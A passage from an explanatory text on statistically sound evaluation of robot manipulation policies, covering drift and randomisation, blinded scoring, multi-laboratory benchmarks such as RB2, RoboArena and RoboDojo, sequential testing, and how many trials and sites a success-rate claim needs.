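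Repeating runs from the same starting arrangements can also reveal a change elsewhere in the room. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran policy A eight more times from four of the same arrangements. It failed every time, although it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from those arrangements. Half of the new failures came from arrangements where it had never failed before. If the true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. The researchers suspect a distribution shift but do not name a cause.

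The order of the trials matters because conditions in a laboratory drift. Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, measured this drift on one of Google's simplest set-ups, in which a robot moves identical foam dice from one bin to another. Two robots ran about 33,000 trials over more than five months with the same software and trained model. Bose and Kuang compared the success rate in earlier periods with a baseline from the last two weeks. Nobody had deliberately changed anything, so nearly all of the earlier periods should have matched the baseline to within chance, but only one did. A team that had tested a new model in each period would have wrongly declared the one in weeks 13 and 14 a winner and the one in weeks 9 and 10 a loser. More trials in each period would only have made these false differences look more certain.

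The cure is to mix the policies, with a computer choosing at random which one runs in each trial. Let $a$ and $b$ be the success rates of policies A and B under ordinary conditions, and suppose that drift shifts both rates by $\delta_1$ in the first week and by $\delta_2$ in the second. If the tester runs A in the first week and B in the second, the expected difference between their scores is

$$(b+\delta_2)-(a+\delta_1) = (b-a)+(\delta_2-\delta_1),$$

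which mixes up the policies with the weeks. If each policy has half of its trials in each week, the drift cancels:

$$\left(b+\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}\right)-\left(a+\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}\right)=b-a.$$

This works only if drift affects both policies equally. If dim light lowers policy A's performance more than policy B's, the comparison is still fair, but its result depends on how dim the light was during the weeks of testing.

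When Bose and Kuang sorted their existing trials into random groups, the differences disappeared. This was almost certain to happen, since random groups drawn from the same trials contain about the same mix of good and bad weeks. The first finding, that an unchanged robot's performance drifts so much, is more informative. Bose and Kuang acknowledge that random assignment takes more work, because the old policy has to run again alongside every new one, though a single baseline can serve several new policies at once.

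Whoever resets the scene and scores the trial should not know which policy is running. An evaluator who knows might place the shirt more conveniently for the new policy, or score a crooked fold more leniently. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also keep the people who recorded the training demonstrations away from the evaluation, because they know how to arrange the robot and the scene for the best chance of success. Blinding can still fail, because an evaluator may recognise a policy by the way the robot moves.

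During each trial, the evaluator fills in a list of yes-or-no questions about the stages of the task and about mishaps such as collisions. Without this record, a tester could mistake a policy with one weak step for a policy that can't do the job at all. Here are some of the results for three pancake policies:

| Result | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped the pancake | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
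| Picked it up afterwards | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Completed the task | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C flipped the pancake every time but mostly failed at lifting it, a difference that its very low score in the bottom row doesn't show.

How a robot fails can matter even more to someone planning to use it at a new site. In another of the team's tests, placing an energy bar on a tray, policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and policy B in 14. In six of its seven failures, A couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it too soon. B picked up the bar in all 20 trials, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. A customer whose bars have slippery wrappers would therefore have more reason to worry about A, and one with an unusual tray about B.

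Software can check some requirements automatically. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write them in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. For a robot that should push a bowl without touching the table, they use

$$\Box\big((\text{contact} > 100) \rightarrow (z > 0.25)\big).$$

The box means "at all times", "contact" is the reading of a sensor on the robot's hand, and $z$ is the hand's height. The rule therefore requires the hand to be above a set height whenever it touches something. The software also calculates the margin by which each run met or broke the rule. But a robot that never reaches the bowl meets the rule by a wide margin, because its contact reading stays near 20. One of the six bowl policies missed the bowl in nine runs, and a tester who looked only at this rule would have rated those runs highly.

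Finally, the tester publishes enough detail for others to judge the test and repeat it. This includes the robot's configuration, the success criterion, the number of trials under each condition, when they took place, and how the starting conditions relate to those in training. Without the last item, a reader may mistake a score on familiar layouts for a score on new ones. The energy-bar report states that each policy ran 12 times on one day and 8 times four days later, from ten starting arrangements similar to those in training, and that collisions did not count as failures. A reader who cares about collisions, or whose tray will be somewhere unusual, can therefore tell that they need other evidence.

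### Why an exact copy behaves differently

A second laboratory can buy the same arm, load the same software and follow the published protocol, and still get a different score. What a policy learns depends on the geometry of the rig where the demonstrations took place. If the camera on the copy points one degree to the side, an object a metre away appears about 17 mm from its true position. If one joint's zero setting is out by half a degree, a hand 70 cm from that joint ends up about 6 mm off. Either error could make a gripper miss a pen. Delay has a similar effect. When a command arrives a tenth of a second late, a hand moving at 20 cm per second travels 2 cm too far before it responds. (These figures are simple geometry, not measurements from a robot.)

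Other differences build up with use. Bose and Kuang mention bumps, wear, changes in lighting, and battery charge, which affects the motors' torque. Worn finger pads grip less firmly, and the same push sends a bowl further on a smoother table. An error early in a trial can also grow, because once the hand strays from the demonstrated paths, the camera images look less like those in training and the policy's next movement is likely to be worse.

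### RB2 and local relative ranking

In *RB2*, Dasari, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the same tests in two laboratories. Both used a Franka Panda, a common research arm, but with different cameras, and one arm stood on a pedestal while the other stood on a custom-built table. The four tasks, inspired by a clinical test of hand function, were pouring, scooping, unzipping a lunchbox and fitting a block into a matching hole. In the pouring task, the robot had to tip 50 grams of almonds into a cup, and its score was the fraction that landed there. Each laboratory tested five learning methods, and each method learned the tasks afresh in each laboratory.

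The 20% figure that Norton and Flynn cite for the difference between laboratories comes from the pouring experiment. Dasari and colleagues conclude that nobody can build precisely reproducible robot set-ups, and therefore that "absolute performance numbers on a benchmark task are meaningless".

A score is a sound measurement of the set-up that produced it, which may be what the owner of that set-up wants to know. The 20% difference is a reason not to compare scores from different laboratories. It comes from only one pair of laboratories, which had different cameras and mounts as well as differences that nobody could control. Two carefully copied set-ups might agree more closely, and a third laboratory's score might be further from both.

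Their remedy is what Norton and Flynn call local relative ranking:

1. A laboratory sets up the task with the published objects and positions. Its robot, cameras and lighting may differ from everyone else's.
2. It installs the best existing methods and measures them on its own equipment.
3. It measures its new method in the same place, by the same protocol.
4. It ranks the methods by their average scores. Two methods share a rank unless a statistical test finds a difference too large to put down to chance.
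5. It sends the ranking to a central collection, which combines rankings from many laboratories into a global one.

Suppose one laboratory reports that grasp planner A succeeds 80% of the time. A second laboratory develops planner D and measures its success rate at 72%, which is 8 points worse than the published figure for A. But when the second laboratory runs A on its own robot, A succeeds only 60% of the time, so D is 12 points better under the same conditions. This comparison is fair only if the second laboratory has installed A properly, because a badly installed baseline makes any new method look better than it is.

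To combine the rankings, Dasari and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each method a positive number $w$, its "worth". With three methods, the probability that a laboratory ranks A first, B second and C third is

$$\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B+w_C}\times\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C}.$$

A computer then finds the worths that make the reported rankings most probable. A laboratory does not have to test every method and can contribute a ranking of just a few. A new method joins the global ranking only after an independent group has tested it.

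The two laboratories agreed more closely on rankings than on scores. The simplest method, which looks at the scene once and then carries out a whole movement without looking again, came first or joint first for all four tasks in both laboratories. A reinforcement-learning method that never completed any task came last every time. The laboratories never ranked any two of the other methods in opposite orders, but one sometimes found a tie where the other found a difference. They disagreed most on the lunchbox task, where the first laboratory put the four better methods in a clear order and the second couldn't separate them. The global ranking for that task oddly puts one method fourth, below another that it had beaten in the first laboratory and tied with in the second. Two laboratories are clearly too few to determine the order of the methods in the middle of the ranking.

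### RoboArena

RB2 requires each laboratory to retrain every method, which limits how many laboratories can take part. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing policies that can run in a new room without further training. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same robot platform, DROID. It consists of a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the robot, all on a mobile table of adjustable height. The evaluators compared seven policies, all trained on the public DROID dataset.

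For each comparison, an evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and returns only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes any instruction for the robot, and runs the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, decides which did better, and writes down why. Starting conditions only have to match within a pair, so the next comparison can use a different room and task.

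Evaluators' stated preferences add information that the progress scores lack. The two did not match in 11% of comparisons. In one case, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but the evaluator preferred the one that went straight to the drawer because the other had been diverted by some plastic food.

The network completed 612 comparisons. A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that A beats B at

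$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The model assumes that all the comparisons take place under the same conditions, which is plainly false when evaluators invent their own tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore add hidden categories of task, 60 by default. Category $t$ has a share $\nu_t$ of the comparisons and a difficulty $\tau_t$. Each policy also has an offset $\psi$ for each category, in case it is unusually good or bad at that kind of task:

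$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\big(1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\big).$$

Each term in the sum is the category's share multiplied by the probability that A solves such a task and B doesn't. Suppose A has ability 1, B has ability 0 and the offsets are zero. In a very easy category, with difficulty −3, A solves 98% of tasks and B solves 95%, so exactly one succeeds in about 6% of comparisons. In a moderate category, with difficulty 0.5, they solve 62% and 38%, and exactly one succeeds in 53% of comparisons. In both categories, A wins 73% of the comparisons in which only one policy succeeds. Difficulty alone therefore changes how often a comparison is informative, but not which policy tends to win. The offsets allow for a policy that is better than another at folding cloth but worse at opening drawers.

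A computer fits the model by repeatedly estimating which category each comparison probably belongs to, then adjusting the abilities, difficulties and offsets to match the evaluators' verdicts. With seven policies and 60 categories, the model has about 550 numbers to fit to 612 comparisons, so the result depends on penalties that keep the abilities and offsets small.

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task after each comparison, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 trials. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by average progress over all these trials and treated that ranking as correct. The ranking from paired comparisons came closer to it than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, and the model with task categories did best. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

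However, the check favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking comes from the same tasks and scenes as RoboArena's comparisons, while the conventional test used its own tasks. The check is therefore good evidence that a sample of pairwise comparisons can recover the ranking that a full test of those scenes would give, but much weaker evidence that the ranking would hold in scenes the evaluators did not choose. It also covers only seven policies on one type of robot.

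Atreya and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Because evaluators choose their own scenes, it is hard to change one condition at a time and measure its effect. A dishonest evaluator could submit false verdicts, and developers might learn to do well in the comparisons without improving the robot's work elsewhere. Sending commands from a remote server also adds delay. Atreya and colleagues found this delay negligible for the mostly static tasks in the study, but it might matter for faster ones.

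### A fixed rig and its single context

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, standardises as much as possible. Besides its simulated tasks, it has 18 tasks for physical robots, six for each of three two-armed models. A standard frame fixes the positions of the arms, cameras, lamps and work surface relative to one another, and evaluators restore each layout with the photograph overlay. Three people score every trial independently under a double-blind protocol. The organisers publish the videos and scores for leaderboard entries, and developers can appeal against a score.

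Each policy has ten trials per task, or 180 in all. On the leaderboard of 3 July 2026, the best of the ten policies, π0.5, completed 23 of its 180 trials, or 12.8%. Expert human operators controlling the same robots remotely completed all of theirs. The success rate of π0.5 varied widely between tasks. On the six tasks for one of the robots, the Piper, it was 10%, 0%, 10%, 0%, 60% and 50%. A single extra success raises a task's rate by ten percentage points but the overall rate by only about half a point. A second round could therefore give noticeably different rates for individual tasks even if the overall rate barely changed.

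The frame makes it much easier for another laboratory to build nearly the same test. But every laboratory that does so will test robots under the same lamps, on the same surface and from the same camera angles. Results from the simulated half of RoboDojo suggest what such a test could miss. For 12 tasks, each policy had half its trials in a standard scene and half in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the highest average score of any policy in the standard scene, 21.98 out of 100. In the random scenes its score fell to 1.57, and six other policies beat it. A laboratory could therefore reproduce the standard-scene result exactly and still pick the wrong policy for varied homes.

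Varied scenes make a ranking more useful for choosing between robots, but even a ranking that holds at a new site doesn't give the success rate there. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between policies' abilities, so adding the same amount to every ability doesn't change its predictions. Suppose that policy A succeeds 95% of the time and policy B 90% at an easy site, and that they succeed 10% and 5% of the time at a hard site. If their results are independent and the evaluator prefers whichever policy succeeds, then at both sites A is preferred in about 68% of the trials where only one policy succeeds.

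| Outcome of a comparison | Easy site | Hard site |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% | 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% |
| No preference | 86% | 86% |

The preferences alone do not show whether both robots nearly always work at a site or nearly always fail there. RoboArena's progress scores do measure how well the policies perform, but as an average over the scenes the evaluators happened to set up. A buyer can use a ranking to choose between two robots, but still needs separate evidence that the better one is good enough for the job.

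### Why laboratories seldom repeat each other's tests

Repeating another researcher's test is hard even for someone who wants to do it. Local ranking was designed for software, and Norton and Flynn point out that it is harder to apply to new hardware. A second laboratory that wants to measure a custom gripper as a baseline has to buy, build or borrow one. Published papers also report robot configurations inconsistently.

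Code also makes replication difficult, because roboticists have not agreed on how the parts of a robot's software should fit together. A laboratory that replicates an experiment with a new grasp planner may have to change how other programs pass data to it, and those changes could cause a difference in the results. Replication is easier in computer vision, where checking a published score usually requires only a computer and the test dataset.

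Repeating a robot test takes a lot of work, and researchers get little credit for it. In 2024 Norton and Flynn wrote that reviewers in computer vision had come to expect comparisons on shared benchmarks, but that robotics had no such norm. A conference on human–robot interaction invited replication studies that year, but Norton and Flynn knew of no similar venue for the rest of robotics.

Some newer benchmarks reward people for running tests. In RoboArena, evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run, and they can use it to have one of their own policies compared with somebody else's. This takes about as much work as testing their policy in their own laboratory, but gives them results from many more places. Several institutions also donate evaluations to researchers who have no robot.

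Developers can test a policy on RoboDojo remotely without handing over the model or its code. To encourage publication, the organisers give a verified place on the leaderboard only to developers who release the trained model, the code and the settings. The policy must also pass a check on layouts that the organisers keep hidden. Academic partners run the official tests without commercial funding. The release requirement suits university groups, who usually want to publish anyway. Companies that keep their models secret cannot get a verified place, so the robots that customers can buy may be the ones that outsiders have checked least.

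## How many trials and how many places a claim needs

Researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real-world trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). That is too few to measure a success rate well even in the room where the trials took place. Running more trials there solves this problem, but the tester needs trials in more places to learn how the robot would do in other rooms.

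### What 18 successes in 20 trials show

Suppose that a robot has the same probability $s$ of success in every trial, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The number of successes $K$ in $n$ trials then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}s^k(1-s)^{n-k}.$$

A robot whose true success rate is 80% will succeed in 18 or more of 20 trials about 21% of the time. A tester who sees 18 successes therefore can't rule out a true rate of 80%.

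A confidence interval collects all the true rates that the result doesn't rule out. For an exact 95% interval, the tester finds the rate at which 18 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, which is 68.3%. This is the lower limit. The upper limit is the rate at which 18 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, which is 98.8%. So 18 successes in 20 trials are compatible with anything from a robot that fails almost one time in three to one that hardly ever fails. (The textbook shortcut based on the bell curve gives 77% to 103%, so it's a poor choice for small tests of good robots.)

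| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many trials. To support a claim of "at least 90%", like the one for the dishwasher robot, the whole interval has to lie above 90%. Even 95 successes in 100 trials are not enough, because that interval starts at 89%.

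The same arithmetic applies to each task in a benchmark. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten trials per task, which gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when a robot succeeds half the time. The paper therefore treats results for single tasks as coarse indicators and recommends at least 100 trials per task for drawing conclusions about individual tasks.

### Telling two policies apart

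Suppose policy A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and policy B in 18. The exact intervals are 46% to 88% for A and 68% to 99% for B. These overlap, but the policies may still differ, because A being very unlucky and B very lucky are unlikely to both happen. A better test is to calculate how often two equally good policies would show a gap this large by chance.

Together, the two policies failed in eight of 40 trials. If they were equally good, those failures would be equally likely to fall on any eight of the 40 trials, and one policy or the other would have at least six of them about 24% of the time. Researchers usually want this figure below 5% before they conclude that one policy is better.

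If the true success rates of two policies were 70% and 90%, a tester would need about 62 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the gap between the rates. For true rates of 60% and 70%, it is about 356 trials of each, according to *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026). The survey adds that this figure assumes independent trials, and that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

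### Stopping when the results look good

Stopping a test as soon as the results look good enough makes a robot more likely to appear better than it is. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 80% and its maker hopes to advertise 90%. If the maker always runs 20 trials, the chance of seeing at least 90% is 21%. If the maker stops after ten trials whenever at least nine have succeeded, and otherwise runs ten more, the chance rises to 41%, because the results can reach 90% at either of two points. This happens even when every trial is fair and the maker reports all of them.

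The same thing happens when a tester compares two policies, checks for a significant difference after every trial, and stops as soon as one appears. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated this with Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates after a fixed number of trials. Repeating the test as results came in raised the rate of false winners above the intended 5%. Adding trials after an inconclusive result and running the test again causes the same problem.

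Their own method, STEP, accounts for the repeated looks in advance. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials per policy, say 50, and an acceptable chance of a false winner, say 5%. Before the first trial, a computer divides the 5% evenly among the 50 looks, so the allowed chance of a false winner rises by 0.1 percentage points with each look. For each look, it then works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It includes as many pairs as it can while keeping the total chance of a false winner up to that point within the allowed limit, whatever success rate two equally good policies share. Early on, only a very lopsided result justifies stopping. If no result does by the fiftieth trial, the tester reports that the data don't show which policy is better.

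Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to results from physical robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run of each | STEP stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with familiar or unfamiliar objects | 80% and 28% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with distracting objects in 20% or 40% of trials | 68% and 59% | 100 | No decision |
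| Putting a carrot on a plate, with the models Octo or OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

The first two comparisons would have needed fewer than half the trials the team ran. For the carrot tasks, Snyder and colleagues calculate that a confident decision would take up to about 500 trials of each policy if the true rates matched the observed ones. The paper's headline saving of up to 32% is relative to other sequential tests. On three simulated tasks taken together, STEP needed 392 trials of each policy, compared with 554 and 578 for two earlier methods and 1,500 for a fixed plan.

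STEP works only with success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* introduced a successor, N-SCORE, that also handles partial credit. It keeps a running measure of evidence $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_{n+1}=X_n\big(1+\xi_n(r_1-r_0)\big).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets before it sees those scores. $X$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets part of it on the new policy. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check $X$ after every trial and declare the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the chance of wrongly declaring it better is at most 5%.

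Across five physical tasks with a fixed plan of 500 trials, STEP would have used 376 trials, and N-SCORE with partial credit would have used 286. In simulation, about 70% fewer trials were needed than under the fixed plan. However, scoring with partial credit compares policies on average progress, and a policy can make more progress on average while finishing the task less often.

Comparing many policies raises the chance of declaring a false winner. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and the simplest remedy is to split the permitted chance of error equally among the pairs, which makes each one much harder to decide. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) shifts the share of decided pairs to undecided ones and chooses which policy to test next as results arrive. This needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than equal splitting.

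They also applied their method to RoboArena's data. After 5,106 trials, it placed five of the seven policies above the sixth, and the sixth above the seventh, but could not separate the top five at 90% confidence. The Bradley–Terry model used for the leaderboard ranked all seven, but the policy in each position from second to fifth changed between 2,450 and 5,106 trials. A buyer would have been wrong to choose the second policy over the fifth because of that ranking.

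All these sequential tests assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions the claim covers. In the towel experiment, the 50 trials of each policy came from five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times. These trials are good evidence that more training helped with those five arrangements, but weaker evidence about others.

### Why 200 trials in one kitchen can count as three

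Trials in one kitchen share its lighting, layout and objects. If a robot fails to open a drawer because glare from a window hides the handle, it may fail for the same reason in every trial, so the tester learns little more from a second failure.

To measure this effect, let each site $i$ have its own success rate $s_i$. These rates vary from site to site, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. A trial at a randomly chosen site succeeds with probability $\mu$, so if success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its variance is $\sigma^2=\mu(1-\mu)$. Two trials at the same site share the same $s_i$, which gives them a covariance of $\tau^2$. Their correlation is therefore

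$$\rho=\frac{\tau^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

It is 0 if the robot does equally well everywhere, and 1 if it always succeeds at some sites and always fails at the rest.

Now suppose that the tester runs $m$ trials at each of several sites, for $n$ trials in all. The variance of the overall success rate is the sum of the $n$ individual variances and the covariances between trials at the same site, divided by $n^2$. Each trial shares its site with $m-1$ others, so

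$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

With independent trials, the variance would be just $\sigma^2/n$. The $n$ trials are therefore worth as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

Suppose $\rho=0.3$ and a robot succeeds 80% of the time on average. Its success rates in different kitchens then have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. In this case, 200 trials in one kitchen count as 200/60.7, or about 3, independent trials. Ten trials in each of 20 kitchens count as 200/3.7, or about 54, and one trial in each of 200 kitchens counts as the full 200. No number of trials in one kitchen can count as more than $1/\rho$, or about 3.3, independent trials.

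Language model evaluations have the same problem when questions come in related groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which results within a group are perfectly correlated, so the whole group counts as one observation.

The formula also applies to starting arrangements within one laboratory. In their energy-bar test, Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran each policy twice from each of ten arrangements. If results from the same arrangement had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 20 trials would give about as much information as 15 independent ones.

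A tester cannot estimate $\rho$ from trials at a single site, because they measure only that site's success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 160 of 200 trials in one kitchen. As an estimate of the average success rate across kitchens, that 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points if $\rho$ is 0 and about 43 if $\rho$ is 0.3.

Automation makes this worse in one respect, because it saves more work on repeating trials than on adding places. *ScaleEvals* (2026) describes a system in which robots keep handling objects inside acrylic barriers without a person resetting the scene. It compares five policies in four set-ups. This is a sensible way to compare policies under the same conditions. But if $\rho$ between set-ups were 0.3, the four set-ups would provide no more information about how a policy does elsewhere than about 13 independent trials, however long the robots ran.

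### The average kitchen and the next kitchen

In a hypothetical test, a robot attempts a task ten times in each of ten kitchens. It succeeds 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 4 and 2 times, for a total of 70 successes in 100 trials.

A tester who treated the trials as independent would report an interval of 60% to 79%. To allow for differences between kitchens, the tester can treat the ten kitchen rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 24.5 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is $24.5/\sqrt{10}=7.7$ points. With only ten kitchens, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from about 52% to 88%. This interval is almost twice as wide as the first, from the same 100 trials.

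Part of the spread among the ten rates is due to chance, since ten trials give only a rough estimate of the rate in each kitchen. Without that part, the estimated standard deviation of the kitchens' true rates is 21 points, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of 36.

When the kitchens have different numbers of trials, the tester can use a cluster bootstrap, which *Randomized Controlled Trials without Data Retention* (2021) explains for experiments on groups. A computer draws ten kitchens at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats, and keeps all the trials from each kitchen it draws. It calculates the overall success rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With only one kitchen, every draw would be identical, so the interval would misleadingly have no width.

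The interval of 52% to 88% is for the average kitchen, but a family wants to know about their own, which might be much better or worse. Combining the uncertainty about the average with the spread between kitchens gives a rough 95% range of 20% to 100% for the robot's true success rate in an eleventh kitchen. A few trials in that kitchen would narrow the range.

Testing more kitchens reduces only the uncertainty about the average. If the maker tested 1,000 kitchens and found the same average and spread, the interval for the average would shrink to about 1.5 points either way, but the range for the next kitchen would still start at about 30%. Both ranges assume that success rates across kitchens follow a bell curve, which is crude for rates close to 100%. To narrow the range for the next kitchen, the maker would have to improve the robot in its worst kitchens, restrict the claim to kitchens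 that are more alike, or measure something about a kitchen that predicts how well the robot will do there.

Readers can easily mistake an interval around an average for a forecast. *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), which tests robot policies on seven tasks, states that its main interval is not a guarantee for each task or a prediction for a new one.

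### Dividing a budget between sites and repetitions

At each new site, somebody has to transport the robot, install it and calibrate its cameras, so it makes sense to run several trials before moving on. If this setup took no effort, the best plan for estimating the average would be to run one trial at each of as many sites as possible.

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give a formula that separates the two choices. They use it for randomly generated scenes, but it works equally well for sites. With $k$ sites and $m$ trials at each,

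$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\tau^2+w/m}{k},$$

where $w$ is the average variance of a single trial within a site. More repetitions reduce only the second term, so the variance can never fall below $\tau^2/k$ without more sites. The simulated benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) likewise treats each scene variant as a unit and repeated runs as observations within it.

To include costs, let $c_s$ be the cost of setting up at a site and $c_t$ the cost of one trial. The total cost is $k(c_s+mc_t)$. Multiplying this by the variance removes $k$ and leaves

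$$\tau^2c_s+wc_t+\tau^2c_tm+\frac{wc_s}{m}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on $m$, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Since $w/\tau^2=(1-\rho)/\rho$, the best number of trials per site is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_t}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

The best number of trials per site doesn't depend on the budget, so a tester with more money should add sites and run the same number of trials at each.

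Suppose that setting up in a kitchen costs £600, a trial costs £10, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the budget is £14,400 (all invented figures). Then $m^*$ is $\sqrt{60\times 0.7/0.3}$, or about 12, and the money pays for 20 kitchens. Here are some other ways to spend it:

| Kitchens | Trials in each | Total trials | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,380 | 1,380 | 3 |
| 5 | 228 | 1,140 | 16 |
| 10 | 84 | 840 | 32 |
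| 20 | 12 | 240 | 56 |
| 23 | 2 | 46 | 35 |

The plan with 1,380 trials would look the most impressive in a sales document, and it is the least informative about the average kitchen.

The tester will have to guess $\rho$ or estimate it from a pilot test at several sites, with at least two trials at each. A moderate error in $\rho$ lowers the effective sample size only slightly. If $\rho$ were really 0.1, the best plan would be 23 trials in each of 17 kitchens, with an effective sample size of 122. The plan with 12 trials in each of 20 kitchens would still give 114.

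When the trials are spread across many kitchens, the tester learns little about any one of them. Nine successes in 12 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 43% to 95%. That uncertainty is acceptable if the claim is about the average home. To claim that the robot succeeds at least 90% of the time in every home, the tester needs many kitchens and many trials in each, and the budget above is too small for both.

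Comparing two robots takes fewer sites if both visit the same ones. Gläßer and colleagues' method can be used to calculate how many kitchens are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. With the spread from the ten-kitchen example and ten trials per kitchen, each robot needs 95 kitchens if each visits its own random selection. Unlimited trials in each kitchen would reduce this only to 67. If both robots visit the same kitchens, 28 are enough. The saving depends on a difficult kitchen lowering both robots' success rates by the same amount, but a short robot and a tall one might struggle in different kitchens.

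But sharing test sites also lets developers tune their robots for those sites. Gläßer and colleagues therefore generate new scenes at test time. Their benchmark fills an IKEA KALLAX shelf with a random arrangement of doors, drawers and empty spaces, and a code for each arrangement lets another laboratory build the same one. They used it to compare a Stretch 3 robot in one laboratory with a Spot robot in another. But a new shelf arrangement doesn't change a laboratory's floor, lighting or staff, so differences in the results could come from the laboratories rather than the robots.

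When the list of tasks is fixed, a tester can run fewer trials by repeating only the least predictable tasks. *JustRUA* (2026) studied AI agents that control robots on 42 tasks, and repeated only the 23 whose scores varied most between rounds. The overall score varied less with this method, which took 111 runs, than with three runs of every task, which took 126. The method works because the tester already knows which tasks are erratic, and it can't replace trials in kitchens that nobody has tested yet.

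All the calculations for new kitchens assume that the tester chose the sites at random from those the claim covers. Homes near the laboratory, or those of employees who volunteer, may be tidier or newer than customers' homes, and testing in more of them won't correct that. Twenty flats in one new building may have the same worktops, cupboards and ceiling lamps, so they could provide little more evidence than one flat for a claim about homes in general.

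## Changing one condition at a time

Trials in many kitchens show how much a robot's success rate varies, but not why. A robot may do badly in one kitchen because of the light, the height of the worktop or the mugs, and all of these change at once when the robot moves to another kitchen. A controlled perturbation test separates these factors by changing one at a time. The tester keeps the task and the success criterion the same and measures how far the success rate falls with each change.

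If a policy succeeds at a rate $s_0$ in the unchanged scene and $s_i$ after change $i$, the tester can report either of these:

$$\text{drop}_i = s_0 - s_i \qquad\qquad \text{retention}_i = \frac{s_i}{s_0}$$

A policy whose success rate falls from 95% to 65% loses 30 percentage points, as does one that falls from 60% to 30%, but the first still succeeds 68% as often as before and the second only half as often.

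Researchers mostly run these tests in simulators, where a computer can restore a scene exactly and then turn the camera by ten degrees without disturbing anything else. (Whether simulated scores match those on hardware is a separate question.)

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

Most of the recent tests start from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm does things like put groceries in a basket, open drawers and place a moka pot on a stove. The best policies now score close to 100%. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores between 95.7% and 97.2% for five policies, and 76.5% for OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from 2024.

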